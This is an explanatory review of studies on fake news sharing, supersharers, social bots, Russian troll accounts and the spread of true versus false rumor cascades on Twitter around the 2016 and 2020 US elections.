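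In a commentary quoted in MindBlog's *Fake News* (2019), Derek Ruths doubted that conservatives simply have a weakness for fake news. He thought it more likely that liberals spread misinformation in ways researchers could not yet measure reliably. The source lists include left-leaning sites, such as Palmer Report and Bipartisan Report, but because they list only websites, they would miss a false claim that spread as a joke, a screenshot or a rumor.

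Most people's feeds also contained mainstream news, and those who got fake news tended to get much more ordinary news. Grinberg and colleagues mapped which sites shared an audience and found a group of national mainstream outlets that supplied 72% of the political links in the average feed on the extreme right and 86% on the extreme left. Another group of sites, about two thirds of them fake news sources, had a heavily overlapping audience, mostly on the right. Of the panel members with at least two fake news links in their feeds, 56% had links from five or more fake news sources.

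### People shared what suited their politics

Conservatives might share more fake news because they have more of it in their feeds, or because they are more willing to pass it on. To separate these explanations, Grinberg and colleagues paired each link a panel member shared with the most recent earlier tweet of the same link in that person's feed. They found that roughly one in 10,000 exposures led to a share.

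Liberals and conservatives shared links from sources that matched their politics at similar rates, with no significant difference between fake and ordinary sources. People generally shared links from sources on the other side less often, but conservatives shared ordinary news at similar rates whether the outlet leaned left or right. Too few conservatives had liberal fake news in their feeds to measure how often they shared it.

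The researchers concluded that political agreement mattered most in what people shared, and that fake news may not be more viral than real news. If so, conservatives outside the small group of supersharers posted more fake news largely because more of it reached them. Their exposure depended partly on whom they chose to follow.

The result has the same limitation as the exposure figures. A rate per potential exposure depends on both whether people saw the link and whether they wanted to share it. The rate could have been the same if Twitter's ranking had shown fake news to more people but a smaller proportion of those who saw it had shared it.

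### Capping the heaviest posters

Since a few accounts posted so much of the fake news, Grinberg and colleagues simulated a limit of 20 political links per person per day. They kept a random 20 of each person's political links from each day and deleted the rest. This removed 32% of the links to fake news sources and 13% of the other political links. Almost all the deleted links came from the top 1% of sharers. The other 99% lost only about 1% of their links.

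Lazer, one of the researchers, argued for such a "speed limit" in the University at Buffalo's *On Twitter, ‘supersharers’ spread majority of fake news* (2019), saying that "sharing tons of content is correlated with sharing tons of garbage". The paper also suggested that platforms could rank frequent posters lower in feeds for the same purpose.

The simulation assumes that people would not react to the limit. A supersharer who could post only 20 political links a day might keep those from Gateway Pundit and drop those from Fox News, or open a second account. The sixteen supersharers posted a median of only 7.6 political links a day, so the cap would not have affected many of them on an ordinary day. Most of the 32% reduction must have come from the few busiest accounts.

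### Why one estimate is 5% and another 25%

In Bovet and Makse's collection of tweets, 25% of the links to news sites went to fake or extremely biased sites. Grinberg and colleagues' 5% measures something different, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. The first two rows below come from Bovet and Makse's data and the others from the voter panel.

| Share | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 25% | Tweets linking to news sites, with extremely biased sites included alongside fake news |
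| 10% | The same tweets, with fake news alone |
| 8.2% | Political tweets with links in a sample from the panel study, each counted once |
| 6.7% | Political links that panel members posted |
| 5.0% | Political links in panel members' feeds, counted once for each member who might have seen them |
| 1.18% | The average member's feed, leaving out the heaviest 1% |

The choice of sites makes the largest difference. Breitbart is part of the 25% but is not on the red or orange lists. The two lists also differ on fake news, although Gateway Pundit, Truthfeed and Infowars are on both.

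The studies also covered different people. Anyone who tweeted in English about Trump or Clinton could be in Bovet and Makse's data, including automated accounts and people outside the United States, while Grinberg and colleagues' panel consists of American voters using their own names. Bovet and Makse measured fake news as a share of links to news sites. Grinberg and colleagues measured it as a share of all web links in political tweets, including links to campaign sites and social media, which makes their figure smaller. Their study period also continued for four weeks after the election, when the share of fake news fell sharply.

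The fake news share falls from 8.2% to 5.0% when each tweet is counted once for every potential viewer, because fake news tweets had smaller audiences in the panel than other political tweets did. For example, a *New York Times* tweet that reached 500 panel members counts 500 times, while a Truthfeed tweet from an account with two followers in the panel counts twice.

The last step, from 5.0% to 1.18%, comes from averaging over people instead of links. If nine people each get ten political links, none of them fake, and a tenth gets 910, of which 100 are fake, then fake news makes up 10% of all the links but an average of only 1.1% of each person's feed. The 25% or 10% figure better measures how much of the election traffic on Twitter pointed to unreliable sites, and the 1.18% figure better describes a typical voter's feed.

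### Supersharers in 2020

Sharing was again concentrated four years later, in a panel forty times as large. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered voters from August to November 2020. On an average day, 7.0% of the political news links posted by the panel went to fake news sources, close to the 6.7% in 2016. In the 2020 panel, 2,107 people, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the fake news links.

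The large number of supersharers made it possible to describe them with much more confidence. Their average age was 58, 17 years above the panel's, and 59% were women and 64% Republicans. The surplus of women appeared only among the Republicans. Supersharers were more common than expected in Florida, Arizona and Texas.

About 5.2% of the voters in the panel followed at least one supersharer. Supersharers supplied almost a quarter of the fake news in the average follower's feed, and for 11.3% of followers they were its only source. But people choose to follow supersharers, and some of these followers would have looked for similar stories elsewhere.

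The suspicion of automation did not hold up for the supersharers of 2020. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues hand-checked accounts that bot-detection software had scored as likely bots, and concluded that at most 7.1% of supersharers were fully automated. Supersharers posted at ordinary hours and were no more likely than other heavy political posters to use apps that can tweet automatically. On average, 75% of a supersharer's posts were retweets, which are easy to do by hand, compared with 33% for the panel. The 2016 group may have been different, but sixteen accounts are weak evidence of that.

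The same researchers tested how well a site's label predicts whether a story is false. They took 50 tweets that linked to fake news sources and 50 that linked to other sites, then searched for a fact-check of each article's main claim. Seventeen of the fake news links led to a known falsehood, compared with one of the 50 other links. The true proportion may be higher because fact-checkers don't check every story. But many links counted as fake news in these studies led to articles that no fact-checker had found false.

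In simulations, if Twitter had identified the supersharers from their posts in August 2020 and suspended them, it would have removed two thirds of the panel's fake news links from September to November. A limit of 50 retweets a day would have been much less precise. It would have removed 42% of the supersharers' fake news but also 46% of their other links, and would have affected almost half of the people who shared the most ordinary political news.

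Baribi-Bartov and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of exposure, like those for 2016, don't account for ranking or recommended tweets. By 2023, Twitter was saying that only about half of the posts in its main ranked feed came from accounts the user followed.

### When Twitter removed 70,000 accounts

After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter banned Trump and about 70,000 other accounts. Stefan McCabe, Lazer and others studied this real removal, rather than a simulated one, and published the results in *Nature* in 2024. According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, Twitter removed 1,361 of the 599,686 American users in their panel, or about 0.2%. These users had posted 4% of the panel's content and 24% of its misinformation.

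So most of the panel's misinformation came from people who kept their accounts. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues similarly found that 63% of their supersharers were still posting almost a year after the attack.

The effect went beyond the banned accounts. About 26% of the remaining panel members had followed at least one of them. Danelski (2024), in *Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse*, reports that these followers shared more misinformation than other panel members before the ban, but less than the panel average afterwards. The number of supersharers fell by more than half, from about 600. Some users who had spread QAnon conspiracy theories left Twitter voluntarily.

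The timing makes it hard to prove the obvious explanation, that followers had fewer false stories to retweet. *Deplatforming Right-Wing Extremists on Twitter Following the January 6 Insurrection* (Esterling, 2022) describes the method of an earlier version as a regression discontinuity design, which compares the trend just before a cut-off date with the trend just after it and treats any sudden jump as the effect of the event. This works if nothing else changed at the same moment. But in the same week, rioters broke into the Capitol, Congress confirmed Joe Biden's victory and news coverage turned against claims of a stolen election. Any of these could have made people share fewer such claims.

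According to Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, McCabe and colleagues could not reliably measure the size of the effect for this reason. The comparison with 2016 suggests that the ban mattered. Misinformation on Twitter declined immediately after Trump won in 2016, but it stayed high until January after he lost in 2020. The rate of sharing among all users was also five times higher in the 2020 cycle than in 2016. This is consistent with the nearly equal 6.7% and 7.0%, which are shares of political links, if people posted many more political links in 2020.

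The study also covered only Twitter. Manoel Ribeiro, who researches content moderation, told Miller and Hendrix that banned users consistently move to services such as Telegram and Gab, so part of the fall on Twitter may have been offset by increases on other services.

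## Bots and Russian-run accounts

Some of the accounts that spread false stories in 2016 were bots disguised as people, and others were run by paid staff in St Petersburg posing as Americans. Estimates of how much the bots mattered vary widely, partly because bot-detection programs often mistake people for bots. The Russian accounts are easier to study because Twitter identified thousands of them. A few attracted many retweets, but together they played a small part in the spread of election tweets.

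### How software scores an account

Most studies of bots in the 2016 campaign used Botometer, a program that researchers at Indiana University released in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. It downloads a few hundred recent tweets by or about an account and calculates more than a thousand features from them. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) sorts these features into six groups: the profile, the account's friends, its network of retweets and mentions, the language of its tweets, their emotional tone and their timing. According to *Analyzing the Digital Traces of Political Manipulation* (Badawy, Ferrara and Lerman, 2018), bots tend to keep the default profile, tweet constantly and post far more retweets than original tweets. They also tend to have few followers, a recent creation date and a random-looking username.

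The program learned these patterns from accounts that researchers had already labeled. The version in use from 2016 to 2018 relied mainly on about 41,000 accounts from an earlier project. That project created accounts that posted meaningless messages and treated their followers as bots, on the theory that no human would follow such accounts.

Botometer passes the features through many decision trees, each of which classifies the account as a bot or a human. The raw score is the fraction of trees that classify it as a bot. A score of 0.3 does not mean that the account has a 30% chance of being a bot or that it is 30% automated, though many users read it that way.

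### How often the detectors are wrong

In tests on labeled accounts, Botometer gave a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human 94% of the time. But about half of its training accounts were bots, while Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that bots made up 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts in 2017. When bots are rare, many of the accounts flagged by even a good detector can be human. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 10% of the people. It will flag 90 bots and 90 people, so half of the flagged accounts will be human.

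Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

P(bot | score) = P(score | bot) × P(bot) / P(score)

The probability that an account with a given Botometer score is a bot depends on P(bot), the share of bots among all accounts. In May 2018 Botometer's developers added this probability to its results, assuming that 15% of accounts are bots. Most studies of the 2016 election had counted every account scoring above a cutoff, usually 0.5, as a bot.

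Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues (2018), in *#DEBATENIGHT*, checked 100 random accounts above that cutoff by hand and found that several were human. They moved the cutoff to 0.6, which reduced misclassification by 3%. They also warned that accounts run by teams of people, such as those of organizations, often score as bots.

Botometer's developers at Indiana consider 0.5 the most accurate cutoff. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018), which several of them co-wrote, reports that its conclusions held at other cutoffs and that scores did not rise with an account's activity. This is reassuring about the choice of cutoff, but it would not reveal a mistake that Botometer makes at every cutoff, such as classifying a retired person who retweets political news all day as a bot. Such mistakes are a real possibility, because the hand checks of supersharers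 in 2020 found that few were fully automated.

Detectors also miss bots. When a group of bots reposts human writing, each account can look genuine, and only their coordination reveals them. A program that scores each account separately will usually miss them.

### How many accounts were bots

Bessi and Ferrara produced the best-known estimate for the election. In 2016 they reported that bots made up about 400,000 of the accounts tweeting about the election (15%) and posted about 3.8 million of the tweets (19%). Rizoiu and colleagues think the estimate may be too high, because Bessi and Ferrara tested the most active accounts and Botometer uses activity as one of its features. Shao and colleagues' finding about activity weakens that objection, but the estimate could still be too high if the most active accounts include a larger share of real bots than the rest.

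Woolley and Guilbeault, whose work Rizoiu and colleagues also cite, tested a random sample instead.

| Study | Accounts tested | Cutoff | Share scored as bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessi and Ferrara | Most active accounts tweeting about the election | 0.5 | 15% |
| Woolley and Guilbeault | 157,504 random accounts tweeting about the election | 0.5 | Over 10% |
| Shao and colleagues | 915 random accounts that linked to low-credibility sites | 0.5 | 6% |
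| Rizoiu and colleagues | 1.45 million accounts tweeting about the first debate | 0.6 | 1.2% |

The last figure leaves out 10,162 accounts that Twitter had suspended by the time Rizoiu and colleagues scored them. Even if all of those were bots, the share would be only 1.9%. But just 34% of the debate accounts had a clearly human score of 0.2 or less, and most of the rest scored between that and the bot threshold. Much of the variation in the table therefore comes from each study's threshold for calling an account a bot and from which accounts it tested.

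### Fourteen million tweets

Shao and colleagues studied whether bots helped spread unreliable news. They merged several lists by journalists and fact-checkers into one list of 120 low-credibility sites. From mid-May 2016 to the end of March 2017, they collected the public tweets linking to those sites' articles (13.6 million) and to fact-checks (1.1 million). They could verify fewer than 15% of the articles they sampled.

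The list, as described in the 2017 draft of the paper by Shao and colleagues, includes The Onion but not Gateway Pundit, the most-tweeted fake news site in Bovet and Makse's study. Shao and colleagues started tracking Breitbart, Ending the Fed and the Denver Guardian only in December 2016, so their data contain none of the links to those sites that people tweeted during the campaign.

To measure the role of bots, they randomly sampled 1,000 accounts that had posted at least one low-credibility link. Botometer could score 915 of them, and 54 scored above 0.5. Those 54 posted 31% of the sample's tweets with low-credibility links, but only four of its 598 tweets with fact-checks. Among the 961 most active accounts in the whole collection, 33% scored above 0.5.

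The true share could be much lower than 31% if the program wrongly flagged a handful of very prolific people among the 54. The paper describes the few accounts behind much of the traffic as "likely bots", but two thirds of the most active ones had scores below the cutoff.

### What the bots did

Shao and colleagues studied when bots shared the 1,000 most viral low-credibility stories. They scored 60,000 accounts that shared the stories on how likely each was to be a bot. Likely bots were most common in the first few seconds after a story first appeared on Twitter. The researchers suggested that this early burst exposed many users to a story and made it more likely to go viral.

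Some sites may have used software to post their own articles on publication, which would also explain the timing. In that case, bots would always come first, even if they had no effect on how the stories later spread. The finding therefore doesn't show that the stories would have failed to spread without them.

Likely bots also tried to attract the attention of well-known users. In tweets with links, the people they mentioned or replied to tended to have more followers than the people other accounts mentioned. One account sent @realDonaldTrump the same false Infowars story, about three million illegal votes, 19 times. The researchers found no evidence that these accounts pretended to be in swing states.

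People retweeted low-credibility articles posted by likely bots almost as often as those posted by other people. Yang and colleagues report that Bessi and Ferrara found the same for election tweets in general. Shao and colleagues also found that articles with more tweets from bots had disproportionately more from humans, which they interpreted as amplification. But popular stories attract both people and bots, so this pattern could arise even if bots caused none of the human tweets.

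Finally, they simulated removing bots. They built a network of 227,363 accounts from the retweets of low-credibility links before the election. They then deleted accounts one at a time, starting with those most likely to be bots, and counted the articles and retweets that remained. Deleting about 10% of the accounts in this order removed most of the retweets.

That would mean deleting some 23,000 accounts. If the network resembled the random sample, in which 6% of accounts scored as bots, many of those deleted would have had scores below the cutoff. Deleting the most widely retweeted accounts worked even better, but those were unlikely to be bots. Like the simulated limits on supersharers, this simulation assumes that nobody else would have posted the same links.

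### Bots in the first debate

Rizoiu and colleagues collected 6.5 million tweets from the two hours around the first debate between Clinton and Trump on 26 September 2016. They wanted to compare the influence of bots and people, but Twitter's data credit every retweet to the author of the original tweet, even if the retweeter found it through someone else.

They therefore estimated the likely paths. A retweet is more likely to have come from an earlier account if that account has more followers and posted more recently. Suppose that Ann, who has 900 followers, posts a tweet, and Bob, who has 100, retweets it almost immediately. If Carol retweets it a moment later, there is about a 90% chance that she got it from Ann and a 10% chance that she got it from Bob. Ann also gets some credit for the path through Bob. An account's influence is its average credit per tweet.

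The average bot had 2.5 times the influence of the average account with a clearly human score. It also had ten times as many followers as the average human, because a few bots had very large followings. The median bot had only 190 followers, compared with 253 for the median human. Clearly human accounts outnumbered bots by 28 to one, and Rizoiu and colleagues did not calculate the combined influence of either group.

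They also found that the average pro-Republican bot was twice as influential as the average pro-Democratic one. But they could assign a party to only 435 bots, based on the hashtags those accounts used. Of these, 57% were pro-Republican, hardly more than the 55% among clearly human accounts.

### The Internet Research Agency's accounts

Rizoiu and colleagues describe @TEN_GOP as a Russian-controlled bot, but people at the Internet Research Agency ran it. Researchers usually call such an account a troll, meaning one that deliberately spreads disinformation or provokes conflict. Either people or software can run a troll account.

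Twitter's count of the agency's accounts grew. The Washington Times (2017) reported on 31 October 2017 that Twitter had identified more than 2,750, which had posted 131,000 tweets in the election period. By the end of January 2018 the count had risen to 3,814, according to Fortune (2018). Twitter later released data on 4,024 Russian accounts, but Salamanos and Iordanou (2020), in *Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse?*, found that only 527 of them had tweeted between 21 September 2016 and the day before the election.

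Most of the accounts gave American locations in their profiles, and several built large audiences under invented identities. @TEN_GOP had 136,000 followers, and @Jenn_Abrams, who posed as a conservative commentator, had 70,000. Others had names such as @Pamela_Moore13, @tpartynews and @America_1st_. In 2018 Botometer's developers added features to catch this sort of disguise. For example, an account looks suspicious if its profile is set to New York time but most of its followers are on Moscow time.

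Only 9% of the 131,000 tweets were about the election. Badawy and colleagues analyzed the text of the agency's tweets in their own collection of election tweets and found that these tweets mostly promoted conservative causes and Trump. The researchers treated everything the accounts posted as a stand-in for fake news because the agency intended to deceive.

That definition is much broader than a list of fake news sites, and it may exaggerate the amount of false news. Salamanos, Jensen and colleagues (2019), in *On the Influence of Twitter Trolls during the 2016 US Presidential Election*, cite research that found most of the Russian accounts' posts were not obviously false. They suggest that an account might first win followers with a believable profile and then post claims that were accurate but misleading. Tyler's voting machine video, which used real footage, is similar.

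### 288 million views and 1.4 million people

Two large numbers from Twitter often appear in accounts of the Russian campaign, and they refer to different groups of accounts.

The 288 million is the number of times the tweets appeared on users' screens (impressions) between September and mid-November 2016. Someone who scrolled past 50 of the tweets added 50 impressions, so the figure is not a count of people. According to The Washington Times, the tweets came from nearly 37,000 automated accounts that showed signs of a possible link to Russia, and not specifically from the agency's accounts. Those accounts posted 1.4 million tweets, which averaged about 200 impressions each.

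The other 1.4 million figure, unlike the first, is a count of people. In January 2018 Twitter began emailing Americans who had interacted with the agency's accounts. Twitter (2018) first announced 677,775 notifications, and by 31 January the total was about 1.4 million. According to the company's criteria, published by BuzzFeed News, Twitter notified people who had retweeted, quoted, replied to, mentioned or liked the accounts or their content during the election period, and people who were following one of the accounts when Twitter suspended it.

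The total of 1.4 million includes people who started following an account after the election and leaves out everyone who saw its tweets without reacting. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) describes the 1.4 million as interactions and the 288 million as views of Russian influence accounts, which blurs both distinctions.

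Eady and colleagues also made their own estimate of how many people might have seen the agency's tweets. They linked survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users to the tweets in their feeds and found that 63% had at least one potential exposure to a Russian account in the eight months before the election. The same share of the roughly 51 million American adults on Twitter would be 32 million people.

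Most of those people had very few such tweets in their feeds. One percent of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian tweets a day, compared with 106 from national news media, and the median feed contained none. Most exposures came through retweets by accounts the respondents followed.

### How much influence the Russian accounts had

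Badawy and colleagues found 221 accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency in a set of 43.7 million election tweets from the autumn of 2016. Other users retweeted these accounts 83,719 times, and conservatives did so about 31 times as often as liberals. Three accounts received 89% of the retweets: @TEN_GOP (49,286), @Pamela_Moore13 (16,532) and @TheFoundingSon (8,755).

The paper also reports that most of the retweets came from Tennessee and Texas. The figure for Tennessee is 49,277, almost exactly the number of times people retweeted @TEN_GOP, an account that posed as the Tennessee Republican Party. These are probably the locations in the Russian accounts' own profiles, not those of the people who retweeted them.

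Salamanos and Iordanou compared the influence of trolls and ordinary users. From 152.5 million tweets they reconstructed about 46,000 retweet cascades, each with at least 100 retweeters, and estimated who could have passed each tweet to whom. If a retweeter could have received a tweet from *n* earlier users, each of those users gets 1/(1 + *n*) points, so two possible sources get a third of a point each. An account's total is the sum of its points for everyone it could have informed.

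The average troll scored 269 points and the average regular user 3.2, so trolls were on average about 83 times as influential. The ratio was about 70 under a second measure, which credits only the most likely source of each retweet. Only 27 of the 233 trolls in these cascades scored any points. @TEN_GOP ranked 27th among all users, and only three other trolls were in the top 1,000. The largest cascade started by a troll had 7,500 retweeters, while the largest started by a regular user had about 83,000.

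Multiplying each average by the number of accounts gives a better idea of the trolls' overall importance. Together they had about 63,000 points, around half of one percent of the almost 12 million held by the 3.6 million regular users. The 822 trolls in the full collection came from several countries, including 294 from Russia and 426 from Iran, although the four most influential were Russian.

This share may be too low. Twitter has since suspended 23% of the regular accounts in the top 100, and some of those may have been disguised accounts that it never publicly identified, though it may have suspended them for spam or abuse instead. A study of retweets would also miss any influence trolls had by prompting other people to write their own tweets. Zannettou and others tried to measure this wider influence with a statistical model in which each post makes later posts more likely for a while.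 According to Salamanos and Iordanou, Zannettou's team found that Russian and Iranian trolls were good at spreading links on Twitter but did not have a dominant effect across social media.

Most of these results are compatible. A few very successful trolls raised the average influence, but the trolls' total influence was small because there were so few of them. The disagreement about bots is harder to resolve. Shao and colleagues classified a third of the most active spreaders of low-credibility links as bots, whereas Salamanos and Iordanou found only four likely bots among the 1,000 most influential regular users. Salamanos and Iordanou ranked accounts by influence instead of activity, and used Botometer's newer and stricter probability. They also included 263 accounts that had disappeared or gone inactive, most because Twitter had suspended them. If many of those were bots, the gap between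 the two studies would be smaller.

None of this shows whether the Russian accounts changed any votes; Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to them and voting.

### Bots and Twitter's own software

Bots could also have spread false stories indirectly, by making them look popular to the software behind Twitter's ranked feed or Trends, its list of popular topics. Yang and colleagues warn that bots can "trick humans and engagement-based ranking algorithms alike". For example, if 200 bots retweet a new tweet that would normally get five retweets in its first minute, software that treats early retweets as a sign of interest will put it higher in real people's feeds. Some of those people will retweet it, and their retweets could keep it near the top after the bots have stopped.

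No known study measured whether bots' retweets moved stories up in users' feeds in 2016. Shao and colleagues found a burst of likely bots in the first seconds of a story's spread, which is consistent with an attempt to do this. But their data show when tweets were posted, not where they appeared in anyone's feed. To measure the effect, a researcher would need Twitter's records of what it showed users and a way to recalculate the rankings without the bots' retweets. If Twitter's software already ignored suspected bots, their retweets might have made no difference to the ranking.

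## How false stories spread by retweet

In the largest study of true and false stories on Twitter, the false ones spread further and faster, mainly because people were more likely to retweet them. The stories date from 2006 to 2017, and most of that period was before Twitter began ranking feeds. For 2016, retweets alone cannot show how much of a story's spread came from people's choices rather than from the software that selected what they saw.

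### Reconstructing a cascade

A retweet cascade is the chain of retweets that starts from one original post. If two people independently post the same false story, they start two cascades. Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original author, so researchers have to work out who passed a tweet to whom. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) chose, from the accounts each person followed, the one that had posted the same item most recently. Many people also named their source in the tweet, and Goel and colleagues estimate that they identified the right account about 95% of the time.

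Four measures describe the result:

- Size is the number of users who posted or retweeted the story.
- Depth is the number of retweet steps from the original post to the most distant retweeter.
- Maximum breadth is the largest number of users at any one step.
- Structural virality is the average number of steps between two users in the cascade, taken over every possible pair.

For a cascade of *n* users, where d(i, j) is the number of steps between users i and j, the formula for structural virality is:

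v = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × the sum of d(i, j) over all i and j

Suppose Ann posts a story and 100 of her followers retweet it directly from her. This is a broadcast, and any two retweeters are two steps apart because the path between them runs through Ann. If Bob instead retweets Ann, Carol retweets Bob, and so on for 100 retweets, Ann and the last user are 100 steps apart.

| Cascade of 101 users | Depth | Maximum breadth | Structural virality |
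|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast: 100 people retweet Ann | 1 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Mixture: ten people retweet Ann, and nine more retweet each of them | 2 | 90 | 3.6 |
| Chain: each person's post gets one retweet | 100 | 1 | 34 |

Goel and colleagues measured about a billion cascades from July 2011 to June 2012, when Twitter's feed was still chronological. The average cascade had 1.3 users, and only one in 4,000 reached 100 users. These larger cascades ranged from nearly pure broadcasts to long branching chains. News cascades with 100 users had a median structural virality of about 3, which is closer to a broadcast than to a long chain.

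### 126,000 rumor cascades

The best-known comparison of true and false stories is *The spread of true and false news online* by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018). They counted any claim on Twitter as news, whether it came in words, a picture or a link, so their method could include something like Tyler's voting machine video. They avoided the term "fake news" because politicians used it to label outlets they disliked.

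"The Spread of True and False News Online" identified stories through Twitter replies that linked to any of six fact-checking sites, including Snopes, PolitiFact and FactCheck.org. For example, if someone answered a tweet about the Pope endorsing Trump with a link to Snopes, the tweet and all its retweets entered the data as a false cascade. The six sites agreed on 95% to 98% of their verdicts. The data contained about 126,000 cascades, in which three million people tweeted more than 4.5 million times. Science News reported that these covered about 2,400 separate stories.

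True stories rarely spread to more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades spread to between 1,000 and 100,000. These counts include only people who tweeted or retweeted the story, so many more may have seen it. No true cascade was more than 10 steps deep, but the deepest false ones were more than 19 steps deep.

The true stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. That ratio must depend on very few true cascades, since Science News reports that none reached many more than 1,600 people.

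People who spread false stories had fewer followers, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently than those who spread true ones, which should have limited the false stories' reach. After accounting for differences between the original tweeters, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones.

Politics was the largest category, with about 45,000 cascades, and false political stories spread fastest. They reached 20,000 people in roughly a third of the time other false stories took to reach 10,000. False political rumors clearly increased during the 2012 and 2016 elections. Some of that increase may reflect extra fact-checking, because a rumor entered the data only if a fact-checker had investigated it and someone had posted the link.

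### Bots and novelty

Vosoughi and colleagues removed suspected bots before their main analysis, using an early version of Botometer. When they put the bots back, true and false stories spread faster by about the same amount, so the gap between them remained. It also remained when they dropped every cascade that a bot had started, and when they used a second bot detector. They concluded that people were responsible for the gap.

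Shao and colleagues' finding that likely bots tweeted low-credibility stories within seconds is compatible with this, because bots could speed up false stories without favoring them over true ones. But any bots the software missed would have stayed in the data throughout.

Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that people preferred false stories because they were more novel. They selected about 5,000 users who had spread rumors and sampled 25,000 tweets that those users could have seen in the 60 days before they retweeted a rumor. A program described each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. If a user's feed had been mostly about football, for example, a rumor about ballot boxes would score as novel. False rumors scored as more novel than true ones on all three measures they used. Replies to false rumors also contained more words expressing surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed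 more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust.

The researchers did not claim that novelty causes retweets. Their measure captures unfamiliar subjects better than startling claims. The false story that the Pope had endorsed Trump might not score as novel for someone who had already read a lot about both men. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, point to emotional language instead. They found that positive language was associated with larger cascades for false rumors but smaller ones for true rumors.

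### What fact-checkers choose to check

Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that somebody doubts, so the true stories in this research are rumors that turned out to be true, not ordinary news such as a routine CNN report on a debate. The way the researchers found tweets also tends to exclude ordinary news, since few people reply to an obviously accurate tweet with a link confirming it.

Fact-checkers can select far more false posts than true ones. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) studied posts from the 2020 campaign that people had reshared at least 100 times. Facebook's fact-checking partners rated about 114,000 of these false and only about 2,000 true.

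Vosoughi and colleagues tested for this bias with a second sample. They ran a rumor-detection program on three million English-language tweets from 2016. Three students then investigated the rumors it found, discarding any that the fact-checking sites had covered. The students agreed on 90% of the 13,240 cascades, and false rumors again spread further, faster and more deeply. This makes it unlikely that the fact-checkers' choices created the gap. But the program was built to detect rumors, so the second sample has no ordinary news either.

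Studies that include ordinary news have found little or no advantage for fake news. Budak found that articles from fake and traditional outlets were shared by about the same number of people, and Grinberg and colleagues found similar sharing rates when the source's politics matched the reader's. Even among rumors, the evidence is mixed. Vosoughi and colleagues cite an earlier study of about 4,000 rumors on Facebook in which the true ones got more shares each, but they consider it too small and too early to be decisive.

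All of these labels miss accurate articles that people use to mislead. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Pranav Goel, Green and colleagues (2025) looked for articles from reliable outlets that sharers of fake news also shared. They think the misleading use of accurate articles may be far more common than links to unreliable sites. For instance, an accurate report of one person's illegal vote could circulate as proof of a stolen election.

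### True and false cascades of the same size

A story that reaches many people has to spread broadly, deeply or both, so large cascades are usually broader and deeper whatever they are about. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, tested whether size alone explained the differences that Vosoughi and colleagues had reported between true and false stories. Using the same data, they compared true and false cascades of equal size. For example, if 20 true cascades and 60 false ones each had 100 users, they would compare the 20 true cascades with a random 20 of the false ones.

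The differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. When Juul and Ugander applied the same test to the videos, pictures, news stories and petitions that Goel and colleagues had studied, differences remained, so the test can detect differences when they exist.

False stories still had larger cascades, which Juul and Ugander attribute to greater infectiousness. This is the average number of further people who retweet from each person who shares the story. If it is R, and R is less than one, the average cascade has this many users:

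1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

The average cascade has five users when R is 0.8 and ten when R is 0.9, so here an increase of an eighth in R doubles the average size. A modest preference for false stories could therefore greatly increase their reach.

Infectiousness changes the size of cascades but not their shape at a given size. Juul explains this in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* with two cascades of four people. One is a broadcast and the other is a chain, but in both the story passes from one person to another exactly three times. Higher infectiousness makes each pass more likely, so it raises the chance of both patterns by the same factor.

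The finding about size is also the most reliable because it doesn't depend on guessing who retweeted from whom. In *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) set aside the two thirds of Vosoughi and colleagues' cascades that had no retweets and reconstructed the retweet paths of most of the rest in several ways. Some versions gave more weight to accounts with many followers, others to accounts that had posted recently. Depth, breadth and structural virality changed a lot between versions. DeVerna and colleagues don't claim that their versions are more accurate, since nobody outside Twitter has the true paths.

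Matching by size excludes the largest false cascades, though, because no true cascade reached much more than 1,600 people, while some false ones reached tens of thousands. The comparison therefore cannot show whether those very large cascades spread in some special way.

In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news...* (2021), Ugander said that restraining accounts with many followers or flagging long sharing chains would slow true and false stories equally. He preferred reminding people to consider whether a story is accurate before sharing it, which other researchers had found reduced sharing of false news but not real news. That approach assumes that people care about accuracy when they share. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) compares sharing to gossip and argues that people pass on striking stories for social reasons, without necessarily believing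 them.

### Human choice and the feed

False stories spread differently on different platforms. González-Bailón and colleagues had Facebook's own records of whose post each person had reshared, so they didn't have to infer the path of each post. In 2020, false posts on Facebook spread more slowly than others, and through longer, narrower chains, even when the researchers compared cascades of equal size. They suggest this was probably because Facebook penalized Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted false claims, but not ordinary users, who started 89% of the false cascades.

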